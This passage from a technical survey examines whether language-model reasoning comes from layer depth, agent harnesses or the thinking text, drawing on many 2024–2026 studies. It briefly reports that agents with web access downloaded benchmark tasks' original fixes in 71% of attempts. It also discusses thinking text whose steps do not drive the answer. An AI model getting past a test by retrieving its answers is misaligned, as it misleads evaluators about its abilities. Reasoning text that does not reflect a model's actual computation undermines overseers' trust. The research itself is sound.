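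However, a model that runs out of context might have failed the task anyway. In one of Liu and Han's runs on the 45 hardest tasks, mini-SWE-agent overflowed Qwen3.8-27B's context 11 times, while the harnesses that summarise old text lost at most one attempt this way. Most of the overflows were on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses. Forgetting does more harm in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who loses the rules of a game has to discover them again.

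### Information, checking and more passes

Besides delivering an answer in a usable form, a harness may supply information from tools, check answers and retry, or run more passes through the network. How much of the reasoning is the model's own depends on which of these the harness does.

When a model uses a tool, it only has to decide what to ask for and how to use the reply. The information in the reply, like the weather report in OpenAI's example, doesn't come from the model's reasoning. Sometimes the information makes reasoning unnecessary. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Zheng and colleagues found fixes in the stored history of some test repositories. When they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

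Tools that run code are a harder case. In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own programs for ARC-AGI-3, including a maze solver and a model of how guards move. Such a program can run millions of steps in a row without passing through the network's layers. The model does the reasoning needed to choose the method and write the program, but the computer running it does the search. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

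Checking and retrying can raise accuracy even if the model never produces a better attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ and a test catches every failure. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 97% of the time. Without the test, nobody knows which attempt to keep, and a random choice succeeds only 30% of the time. The gain in this example comes from repetition and the test, while the model's reasoning stays the same.

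Rather than just starting over, real agents usually read the error message, look for its cause and change the code. That diagnosis is reasoning by the model, and so is a model's review of its own work when the harness asks for one. Jain's harness combined specifications with checks, so the experiment cannot show whether Luna needed the information, the checks or the chance to diagnose its mistakes.

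The model is most clearly doing the reasoning when the harness makes it run more passes through the network. The harness can restart the decoding loop after a tool call or request more output after a response reaches its length limit. According to Huxiu, Y Combinator built a tool that stops an agent from finishing until it has used a minimum amount of time or tokens. In each case, the network computes every new token that the harness allows.

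Text between actions can partly replace a separate thinking text. When Liu and Han turned off thinking in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the 45 hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. The fall is about five tasks, so it could be noise, but the other two results suggest that an agent can sometimes manage without separate thinking.

Extra passes help most when they can build on earlier ones. On the ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider adapter than with the standard harness, because it did not have to rediscover what it had already learned.

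## Whether longer thinking uses the layers differently

If reasoning happens in the late layers, one would expect a model to use more of its depth when it thinks for longer or works on a harder problem. If it happens in the decoding loop, the model could write more tokens while processing each one through the layers in much the same way. Researchers have looked for a change in depth by comparing thinking models with the models they were trained from, comparing different answers from one model, and following agents over many turns. Others have repeated layers to test whether extra depth can replace written steps.

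### The same layers before and after distillation

A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has the same layer structure as its base but different weights. Hu and colleagues compared four such models with their Qwen2.5 bases and with Qwen's instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the layer at which the cosine measure of effective depth changes sign. Each cell lists the results for HellaSwag, GSM8K and the 2024 AIME, in that order.

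| Size | Layers | Base | Instruction-tuned | R1-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16, 16, 16 | 16, 20, 19 | 17, 16, 17 |
| 7B | 28 | 16, 11, 16 | 17, 20, 18 | 16, 16, 16 |
| 14B | 48 | 27, 30, 30 | 27, 32, 30 | 26, 30, 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43, 46, 46 | 43, 46, 43 | 42, 42, 46 |

Of the twelve comparisons between a distilled model and its base, six show no difference, three show a later transition and three show an earlier one. The average shift is less than a tenth of a layer. Compared with the instruction-tuned versions, the distilled models make the transition 1.4 layers earlier on average. On the two logit-lens measures, distilled and base models are at most two layers apart, except for the stray reading at layer 1 in the smallest model.

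The two largest shifts on the cosine measure are both on GSM8K and go in opposite directions, five layers later in the 7B model and four layers earlier in the 32B model. The measure therefore seems noisy by a few layers, and the comparison could miss a real change of that size. A large change is unlikely, though. If distillation had led the 32B model to use another fifth of its layers, its transition would have moved by about 13 layers.

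A more important limit is that the paper reports measurements only on prompts from the three benchmarks and on answer tokens, not on the long working that the distilled models write for themselves. This lets different models process the same text, but it shows only that distillation hardly changed how the layers respond to a given passage. A model might still use its layers differently in the middle of its own working, for example when two of its results conflict and it has to work out which is wrong.

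Hu and colleagues conclude that thinking models do better because they reason over longer text, not because each token gets deeper computation. Their figures support the claim about depth, but they did not vary the length of the text, so they inferred the claim about length by ruling out depth. Kurtulush provides some more direct support for the claim about length. He assigned each of five tests a serial depth based on complexity theory, and the gain from written working tended to rise with that depth (a rank correlation of 0.66 across 15 pairs of model and test). However, five tests are very few for such a correlation, and the models were ordinary chat models, not thinking models.

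### Tokens that settle late

An average over a whole test could hide a change that affects only some tokens. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tokens as thinking models wrote their own answers. Their measure, the deep-thinking ratio, is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only near the top of the network.

For each token $t$ and layer $l$, they use the logit lens to read a distribution $p_{t,l}$ from the residual stream. They then compare it with the final distribution $p_{t,L}$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in which $H$ stands for entropy:

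$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L} + p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The settling layer $c_t$ is the first layer at which it falls to a threshold $g$ or below, and the ratio for an answer of $T$ tokens is the share that settle in the top part of the stack:

$$c_t = \min\{\,l : D_{t,l} \le g\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\bigl[c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil\bigr]$$

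The paper defines $c_t$ with a running minimum, which gives the same layer. With its settings of $g = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$, a token in the 36-layer gpt-oss model counts as deep-thinking if it settles at layer 31 or later. A weakness of this definition is that a token counts as settled as soon as the divergence dips below the threshold, even if it rises again afterwards.

In a sample answer, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late, which is roughly what a measure of effort should show. The final answer, 13, also settled earlier once the model had written it before.

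Chen and colleagues tested eight variants of thinking models on four sets of hard mathematics and science problems. The variants were the two gpt-oss models at three effort settings each, a Llama model distilled from R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They generated 25 answers per question, sorted the answers into five bins by deep-thinking ratio, and correlated the ratio with the average accuracy in each bin. This correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of variant and test. The correlation between number of tokens and accuracy averaged −0.594, so for a given variant and test, longer answers were more often wrong.

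The figure of 0.687 is weaker evidence than it seems, because each correlation is calculated from only five points. Grouping many answers into a bin averages out most of the variation between them, so the ratio could be a poor guide to whether a given answer is right. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the correlation was 0.855 on the 2025 AIME but −0.657 on the 2024 AIME.

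The result also depends on the measure of distance. For the larger gpt-oss model at medium effort, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence changed the correlation on the 2025 AIME from 0.869 to −0.698. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, the correlation fell from 0.895 to 0.409. Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence is unstable here because early layers spread their probability over many tokens that later layers rule out. They may well be right, but both divergences measure how far an intermediate prediction is from the final one. If late settling were a reliable sign of good reasoning, the choice between them should not reverse the correlation.

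A more practical test compared answers to the same question, so the ratio could not have been merely separating easy questions from hard ones. The researchers generated 48 answers to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. With the larger gpt-oss model at medium effort, this scored 94.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48. The difference is less than one problem in 30, but the method used about half as many tokens because the researchers could stop unpromising answers early.

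They could stop them very early. Selecting answers by the ratio over the first 50 tokens worked as well as using the ratio over the whole text (94.7% against 94.0%). The answers averaged about 6,400 tokens, and in the first 50 a model has usually done little more than restate the problem and choose a way to set it up. Detecting a good start may be useful, but it is hard to see how those tokens could measure the depth of the later reasoning. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same idea to study reasoning traces, notes that the deep-thinking label applies to too many tokens to be informative by itself.

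### Why more effort lowers the ratio

The gpt-oss models also let researchers change the effort setting while keeping the weights the same. Chen and colleagues found that on the 2025 AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model was more accurate at higher effort but had a lower deep-thinking ratio. This seems to contradict the positive correlation between accuracy and the ratio within each setting.

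The explanation is mostly arithmetic. The ratio divides the number of late-settling tokens by the length of the text, so it falls whenever the text grows faster than that number. In one pair of sample answers to the same geometry problem, the correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 710 late-settling tokens. The incorrect one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 late-settling tokens. Measured by the count, the incorrect answer involved more than five times as much deep thinking, even though its ratio was lower.

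The same thing could happen between effort settings in two ways. A model at high effort might divide the work into smaller steps, so that each token needs less computation. Or the difficult tokens might need as much computation as before, with more checking and restating between them. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that higher effort moves computation from depth to length, but their figures don't distinguish between the two.

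In both cases, the more accurate setting uses the top layers less per token, the opposite of what a simple version of the late-layer view predicts. The total number of late-settling tokens may still go up, but if it does, that is because the decoding loop runs for longer.

Newer models work the same way. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, cites DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Raising the model's effort from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%. Its average answer to a 2026 AIME problem grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens, which took about two and a half times as many passes through the same number of layers.

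*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) contains evidence on the other side. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal vectors into many individual features, and finds that features linked to reasoning differ most from non-thinking behaviour in the last part of the network. The most active tokens also change, from mainly content words at layer 20 to words that organise an argument, such as "if", "so" and "but", by layer 30. The paper interprets this as a sign that later layers control the course of the reasoning.

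This would fit the small experiment in which late MLPs helped determine when a model stopped thinking. However, a thinking model writes "so" and "but" far more often than a model that answers directly, and the late-layer features might differ because the text differs. A correlation can't show whether those layers influence the reasoning or only respond to its wording.

### Agents over many turns

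The best evidence that models sometimes use more layers comes from agents. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, argue that earlier studies missed the effect because they tested models on single questions, whereas an agent must track a changing situation. They collected multi-turn records of agents doing research, writing code and analysing tables, and measured how models processed each turn.

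The main test adapts the layer-skipping experiment of Csordás and colleagues. In a 48-layer Qwen3 thinking model working through a coding task, the dependencies between layers were sparse and mostly local in the first turn. By the fourth turn, they were dense and spanned most of the stack. A second test measured how skipping a layer in the earlier text affected later predictions. Layers 10 to 45 had little influence in the first turn and much more in the fourth.

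If this finding holds up, it would weaken the middle-layer view without particularly supporting the late-layer view, since layers 10 to 45 are most of the network. The case for the middle layers relied partly on the observation that the second half of the network produces almost nothing that later tokens can use, but here it seems to produce a good deal.

However, the text the model has to process also grows with each turn. The main test reports the largest effect at any position in that text, so a longer text has more chances of producing an extreme value. Suppose one position in a thousand shows a strong dependence between two layers by chance, independently of the others. The probability of at least one such position is then 39% in a text of 500 tokens and 99% in a text of 5,000. A map of these maximum values would therefore tend to show more strong dependences in later turns, even if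 the model processed every token in the same way.

Cui and Luo repeated the analysis on two separate subsets of the data. They also had Qwen process records written by a Minimax model, in case the effect came from a model reading its own style. Both checks reproduced the pattern, but neither addresses length, because the same results would be expected if length were the cause. Padding the first turn with unrelated text until it was as long as the fourth would have been more informative. Later turns also contain more code, tables and error messages, which may need different processing whether or not the agent is planning.

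The same study also compares Qwen3-30B-Thinking with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a close relative that has the same number of layers but doesn't think at length. Here its results agree with those of Hu and colleagues. Across three measures of effective depth and three kinds of task, the layer was the same for both models in seven of nine comparisons and differed by one in the other two. On code, for example, the cosine measure changes sign at layer 20 in both models, and the transition in the KL measure is at layer 44 in both.

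In the table, GLM-4.5-Air's cosine transition comes 28% of the way up the stack on research tasks and 74% of the way up on code and tables. This difference between tasks is far larger than the change from training a Qwen model to think. Cui and Luo suggest that GLM-4.5-Air's mixture of shared and specialised experts may be responsible, although they did not trace which experts it used.

### Repeating layers instead of writing steps

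Another way to test how much depth matters is to add more and see whether the model can then do without written steps. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs a block of layers several times before it predicts a token, feeding the block's output back in each time. RYS similarly repeated layers in finished models, but looped models learn to use the repetition during training. They gain serial steps without writing anything, and each round passes the whole internal vector to the next, rather than a single token.

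Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, built a small model to show clearly how rounds relate to steps. It had to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Attention could only move information between neighbouring points, so each round could carry it across only one link. The model therefore did no better than chance when it ran fewer rounds than the path had links. With enough rounds, it was perfect on paths of up to 8 links, although it had trained on paths of 5 or fewer. At 10 links it fell back to chance, however many rounds it ran. A wider version could solve some of those paths, so extra rounds help only if the model has the capacity to use them.

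The results were weaker on ordinary sentences about family relations. Accuracy on chains of five relations rose from 69.8% with one round to 81.7% with twelve, but accuracy on chains of nine was close to chance.

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) ran a similar test on a language model. SanSi builds on Ouro-1.4B, whose 24 layers ran four times per token in pretraining. They trained it to run those layers up to eight times and then choose among given options, without writing out any reasoning steps. One task is a chain of statements about who is lying. For example, if Omar is known to be honest, Bert says Omar is honest, and Ben says Bert is lying, then Ben must be lying. Working this out requires following the chain. They trained the model on chains of up to 8 statements and tested it on chains of up to 16. They counted a length as solved if accuracy was at least 75% at that length and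 at every shorter one.

| Times through the 24 layers | Longest chain solved | Layer passes per statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 | 8.7 |

Doubling the depth roughly doubled the length of the chain SanSi could solve. On chains of 9 to 16 statements, longer than any in training, it was at chance after one loop (49.9%) and reached 72.6% after eight. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters, solved chains of up to 3 statements after the same training and was at chance on the chains of 9 to 16. Four times as much training raised its limit to 5 but left it near chance on those longer chains. In the second task, which closely resembles the cup problem, five people swap objects. SanSi could follow an object through 2 changes of hands after one loop and 9 after eight.

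The steady growth reflects the method SanSi learned rather than the minimum depth the task requires. As with the cups, a network could in principle merge neighbouring statements in pairs and need far fewer rounds, but SanSi seems to have learned something closer to following the chain one statement at a time.

SanSi also uses more depth on harder problems, unlike the ordinary models that Hu and colleagues measured. A standard model can spend more computation on a hard problem only by writing more. Ouro has a learned rule for when to stop looping. On the liar chains, this rule stopped SanSi after an average of 3.6 loops for a single statement, 6.5 for eight and 7.7 for sixteen. In a broader test of 10,027 decisions, SanSi's answers settled after an average of 1.4 loops on questions that three ordinary models all answered correctly, and 3.0 loops on questions that only one of them answered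 correctly.

On the broader test, accuracy rose from 58.4% after one loop to 72.0% after eight, and the second and third loops accounted for 88% of the gain. Running SanSi for 16 loops, twice as many as in training, lowered the score to 70.1%. Extra loops can also undo a correct answer. SanSi answered 11.7% of the questions correctly after an earlier loop but incorrectly after the eighth.

Some of the gains are hard to describe as reasoning. SanSi scored 15.1 points higher than an ordinary model of the same shape on multi-step reasoning, and 17.6 points higher on knowledge questions. But in Kurtulush's tests, written working helped far more in mathematics than on knowledge questions. The comparison is loose because the models and questions were different, but it suggests that looping and written working help in somewhat different ways.

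### Loops against a written solution

SanSi was never compared with a model that writes out its working. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) makes such a comparison on GSM8K for its own method, LOTUS. LOTUS inserts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, runs the whole model over them six times, and then writes only the answer. During training, the target for each blank position is the token that a written solution would have at that point.

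Llama-3.2-3B scored 38.3% when trained to answer directly, 71.5% when trained to write out its steps, and 70.0% with LOTUS. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of short equations, writing out the steps and using LOTUS scored almost the same (68.4% and 68.1%), and LOTUS cut the time spent on the intermediate steps from 964 to 141 milliseconds.

When the trained model was stopped early, its score depended on how many loops it had run, rising from 22.7% after one to 55.0% after three and 70.0% after six, then dipping to 69.3% after seven. These numbers exaggerate what each loop contributes, because the model wasn't trained to stop early. Even a model trained from the start with two loops scored only 14.6%, far below the 38.3% for answering directly, so having too few loops can evidently be worse than having none.

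LOTUS still uses the written steps as training targets. Fan and colleagues also trained a version whose only target was the final answer. It scored 63.3%, achieving nearly four-fifths of the full method's gain over answering directly. With the full method, applying the model's output matrix to the final vectors at the blank positions gives the correct token of the written solution 71% of the time, so the intermediate results are still present even though the model never has to sample them.

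This is good evidence that a short calculation doesn't have to pass through sampled words. Six rounds did about as well as a full written solution, so most of the tokens in that solution could not have been separate serial steps. But 99% of GSM8K problems need at most six steps, and the model needed a blank block for each step. Nobody has shown that the method works on problems that take a thinking model 20,000 tokens.

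### Loops inside a thinking model

A model can also loop its layers and write a long thinking text. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*, report the best results so far for this combination. They further trained existing Qwen3 base models on long worked solutions in mathematics and programming, both with and without loops. In the looped versions, the middle half of the layers runs three times. The 28-layer model runs its first 7 layers once, the next 14 three times and the last 7 once, which makes 56 layer passes per token instead of 28. Each round can use several outputs from the previous round, combined with learned weights, whereas most earlier designs passed on only the last output.

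| Model | Tests | Without loops | With loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | seven in mathematics and programming | 43.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | five harder ones | 36.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | the same five | 42.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | the same five | 55.1% | 60.6% |

These gains are much larger than any from repeating layers without training, and they occur in models that may write up to 32,000 tokens. The 4B model with loops did better than the 8B model without them. On the five harder tests, the gain shrank from 9.2 points in the 4B model to 5.5 in the 30B model, so it is unclear how much the largest systems would gain.

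Sukthanker and Cameron found that nine extra layer passes barely helped a thinking model, but this now seems to reflect a lack of training with repeated layers. How much training a model needs is less certain. Gan and colleagues saw no gain when they added loops to a model pretrained without them, but they froze the original weights and trained small additions on 12,800 items, whereas Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 572,000 solutions. Zhao and colleagues also describe the gains so far from training looped models from scratch as modest or even negative at comparable compute.

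With loops, the 1.7B model used 15% fewer tokens per question (15,302 instead of 18,019) and 36% fewer per correct answer. But each token took twice as many layer passes, so the looped model still used about 27% more layer passes per correct answer. Both versions continued to improve when they could write more. At least in these models, depth and length complement each other. Looping reduces the number of tokens the model needs, but that number is still in the thousands.

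Results from looped models add little support for singling out the middle layers, even though some of these models repeat only those layers. Zhao and colleagues retrained eight earlier designs on the same data. The best design that loops only the middle half of its layers scored 49.0%, and the best that loops every layer scored 49.2%.

The learned weights hint at which tokens benefit from depth. The 1.7B model draws more on the outputs of earlier rounds when it processes words such as "But" and "Wait", and more on those of later rounds when it processes digits and mathematical symbols. This matches the gpt-oss answers, where numbers settled late, but it fits less well with the idea that the words that steer an argument get the deepest computation.

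## Whether the words of the thinking text matter

Looped models can do short calculations without writing anything down, but a standard thinking model has to write, and writing might help for several reasons. The words might hold intermediate results for later steps to use. They might be irrelevant, if each extra token just gives the network more computation before it answers. Or they might act as a prompt that helps the model recall something useful from its training. The decoding loop runs the same way in each case, so researchers try to distinguish these explanations by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

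Whether the thinking text accurately describes the computation is a separate question from whether the answer depends on it. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a process from one pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. Suppose a model solving the cup problem writes down the row after every swap, but always replaces each letter with the next one (and E with A), so that BACDE appears as CBDEA. Every line misstates the row, but the model works out each line from the one before, so changing a letter in line 20 would change the final answer. By contrast, when gpt-oss writes that 2 + 2 is simple arithmetic, the remark is true, but the model could presumably answer without it.

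### Dots in place of words

Filler tokens are text that contains no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. They give the network more columns of vectors to work with, but they can't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom, because the tokens are the same whatever the network has computed. They can therefore add parallel computation but not a longer chain of steps.

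Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can use a string of dots in place of thinking text to solve a problem. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether a list of short digit strings contains any three that add up to zero in every position, modulo 10. With 12 strings, the model scored 100% with dots before the answer and 66%, close to guessing, without them. With six strings, it could learn the task either way.

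The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples showed written working that splits into independent sums. When the written examples contained steps that depended on earlier results, the skill failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues point out that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ with any polynomial number of dots, so dots can't replace a long chain of dependent steps.

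Tests in 2023 found that filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) and Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks's *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) report that it helps many newer models without special training. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model must answer without written working.

| Model | Task | No filler | With filler | Study |
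|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | linked equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | linked equations | 18.4 | 36.4 | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | sum of two recalled facts | 21.1 | 24.1 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | generated arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | easy competition problems | 45.2 | 51.0 | Greenblatt |
| GPT-4.1 | generated arithmetic | 15.8 | 14.3 | Greenblatt |
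| Gemini 3 Pro | generated arithmetic | 53.2 | 31.8 | Greenblatt |

The linked equations are short chains, such as finding 3*da* − 79 when *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. A chain of this length fits within DeepSeek V3's 60 or so layers, so filler can help even though each step depends on the one before. Gemini 3 Pro's drop in score seems specific to filler, because repeating the problem ten times instead raised its score to 68.3%.

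On the competition problems, written reasoning raised Opus 4.5's score by 45 points, while filler raised it by only about 6. Lengthening the filler by counting to 3,000 instead of 300 left the score at 50.2%, and dots or placeholder Latin worked about as well as numbers.

Brauer and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine what the network does at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the late layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers still appeared, but the sum did not.

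To check that the model uses these values, they copied the vectors stored at 100 dots from one problem into another. On questions that add a given number to a recalled fact, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. For sums of two facts, replacing the vectors at only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing them all. The answer therefore depends on what the network stores at the dots, even though the dots themselves contain no information about the problem.

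The computation over dots looks different from written reasoning. With dots, the intermediate values of the linked equations appeared in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. The comparison was made by eye and covers one task, but it fits the idea that filler adds positions to a single pass, while writing out steps lets the model start a new pass from an earlier result.

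Filler may sometimes improve answers without giving the model more computation about the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on three tasks and found gains of up to 13 points, depending on the model, the task and the type of filler. Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers better with filler even when the filler positions could not attend to anything before them. Those positions could not have been working on the multiplication, so the filler may have helped by changing how the model spread its attention. Filler can also disrupt the answer format. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

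In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 points, and smaller models tended to gain more than stronger ones. In Greenblatt's tests, the weakest models gained almost nothing. Format might also explain this difference, since Greenblatt's models had to produce a number rather than choose from a list of answers.

### Changing the words in a trained model

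If the words hold intermediate results, the numbers in a worked solution should matter more than the language around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested this on long multiplication and on dynamic programming, where each result builds on a table of smaller ones. Removing every token that was neither a number nor a symbol had little effect. The study then replaced the written numbers with special tokens, each holding an entire number in a form people can't read. This worked better than ordinary numbers for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse for dynamic programming with larger values. These tasks mostly require storage, so they favour the storage explanation, but the results still show that a model can use an intermediate result that people can't read.

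Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran the best test on thinking models, in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They gave three Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro. After each model wrote its thinking text, the researchers cut the text off at every tenth of its length, gave the partial text back to the model and made it choose an answer immediately. Accuracy rose as the models received more of their text. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 31–42% with none of the text to 49–73% with all of it.

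They then replaced the working with other text of the same length. The ranges cover all five models and both tests.

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| its own working | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| working from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| its own working with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Random tokens provide as many extra columns as the real working does, so length alone can't explain the gain. Working taken from another question has the right style but was often harmful. Of these texts, the shuffled one comes closest to testing the recall explanation, since it contains every relevant word but no argument. It helped somewhat, so related words seem to have some value, but its largest gain was well below the smallest gain from the intact text.

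These controls have limits. Models never had to use shuffled text in training, so they may miss information that it still contains. The complete working also usually states the answer near the end, and accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the text, so part of the gain may come from the model copying a conclusion it has already written. The answer would still depend on the words, but this would be little evidence about the steps that led to the conclusion.

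Ballon and colleagues also gave stronger models part of a weaker model's reasoning, in cases where that reasoning was leading the weaker model to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, stronger models that had to answer immediately were right in 21–34% of cases when given a fifth of the text and 16–25% when given four-fifths. When they could continue reasoning first, they were right in 43–68% of cases with a fifth of the text and 25–50% with four-fifths.

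Only text passed between the models, not internal vectors, so the second model could continue from the words alone. The lower success rate with longer text suggests that a wrong argument becomes harder to recover from as it grows. But the weaker model had also had more time to correct itself by then, so the questions it still got wrong were probably harder.

### Training on another maze's working

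The most surprising evidence that content is unimportant comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* explored it, and a correct path. A* explores the most promising squares first, and its record lists each square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. These records follow exact rules, so a program can check whether a model has written a valid one, which no program can do for pages of English.

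The researchers trained a second model on swapped records, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the search record of an unrelated maze. They trained a third model on the paths alone. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

| Trained on | Same type of maze | Kruskal mazes | Depth-first mazes | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
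| correct records and paths | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| swapped records and correct paths | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on swapped records did about as well as the model trained on correct ones, even though it never wrote a valid record for a maze it solved. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on the first type of maze to 99.5%, and it still wrote no valid records. Another model had learned from correct records of cave-like mazes. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

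So a text can help without being true of the problem, but the experiment doesn't show how it helps. Nothing in the swapped records would have trained the model to write about the maze it was given. The records it wrote may have been filler that gave it many extra positions for working on the real maze in parallel. The model may also have learned general facts about grids from the swapped records, such as which squares are next to each other. Training another model with equally long strings of dots would help to separate these explanations.

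Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped records. Accuracy was high when the records were all correct or all swapped, and lower when they were mixed. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn to use its record or to ignore it, but can't do either reliably when only some of the records are relevant.

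That would also reconcile this result with the probing study, in which thinking text from another question was useless or harmful. The maze model had learned from the start not to rely on its record for information about the maze, whereas the Qwen3 and gpt-oss models had learned to write relevant text, which was then replaced. The maze experiment shows that training can produce a model that doesn't rely on the meaning of its thinking text, although the probing study found that the Qwen3 and gpt-oss models do.

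The maze models are small, but the finding may extend beyond them. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mazes. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which urges researchers to stop treating such text as thinking, describes a similar experiment on question answering, in which models trained on incorrect working did better than models trained on correct working.

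### How many steps affect the answer

Even in a model that relies on its text, many individual steps may do nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, changed the numbers in one step slightly, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its probability of giving its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Their true-thinking score averages the size of the two changes:

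$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\bigr)$$

They call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moved the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Checks of earlier work could be decorative too. Sometimes a model wrote a correct check and then gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers that came before the check.

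When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron3-Super the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. The study therefore supports both sides, since much of the text is dispensable but the answer depends heavily on the remainder. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened solutions. Its working on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens on average, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.)

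Researchers can also change whether a model uses a step by altering its internal vectors. Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference between the vectors at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the vectors at steps containing an error the model had been ignoring. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, this turned 55% of correct answers on a mathematics competition into wrong ones, compared with 4% for a random vector. The effect was strongest at layers 15 to 22 of 28, which include both middle and late layers.

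A low score doesn't prove that a step is useless. If a model computes the same number twice, altering either copy may change nothing, even though the model needs one of them. The pruning test partly addresses this problem, because it would tend to remove both copies. Forcing an immediate answer creates a harder problem, because an early step may set up a calculation that the model hasn't done yet. The model then can't give the right answer with or without the step, so the score is close to zero.

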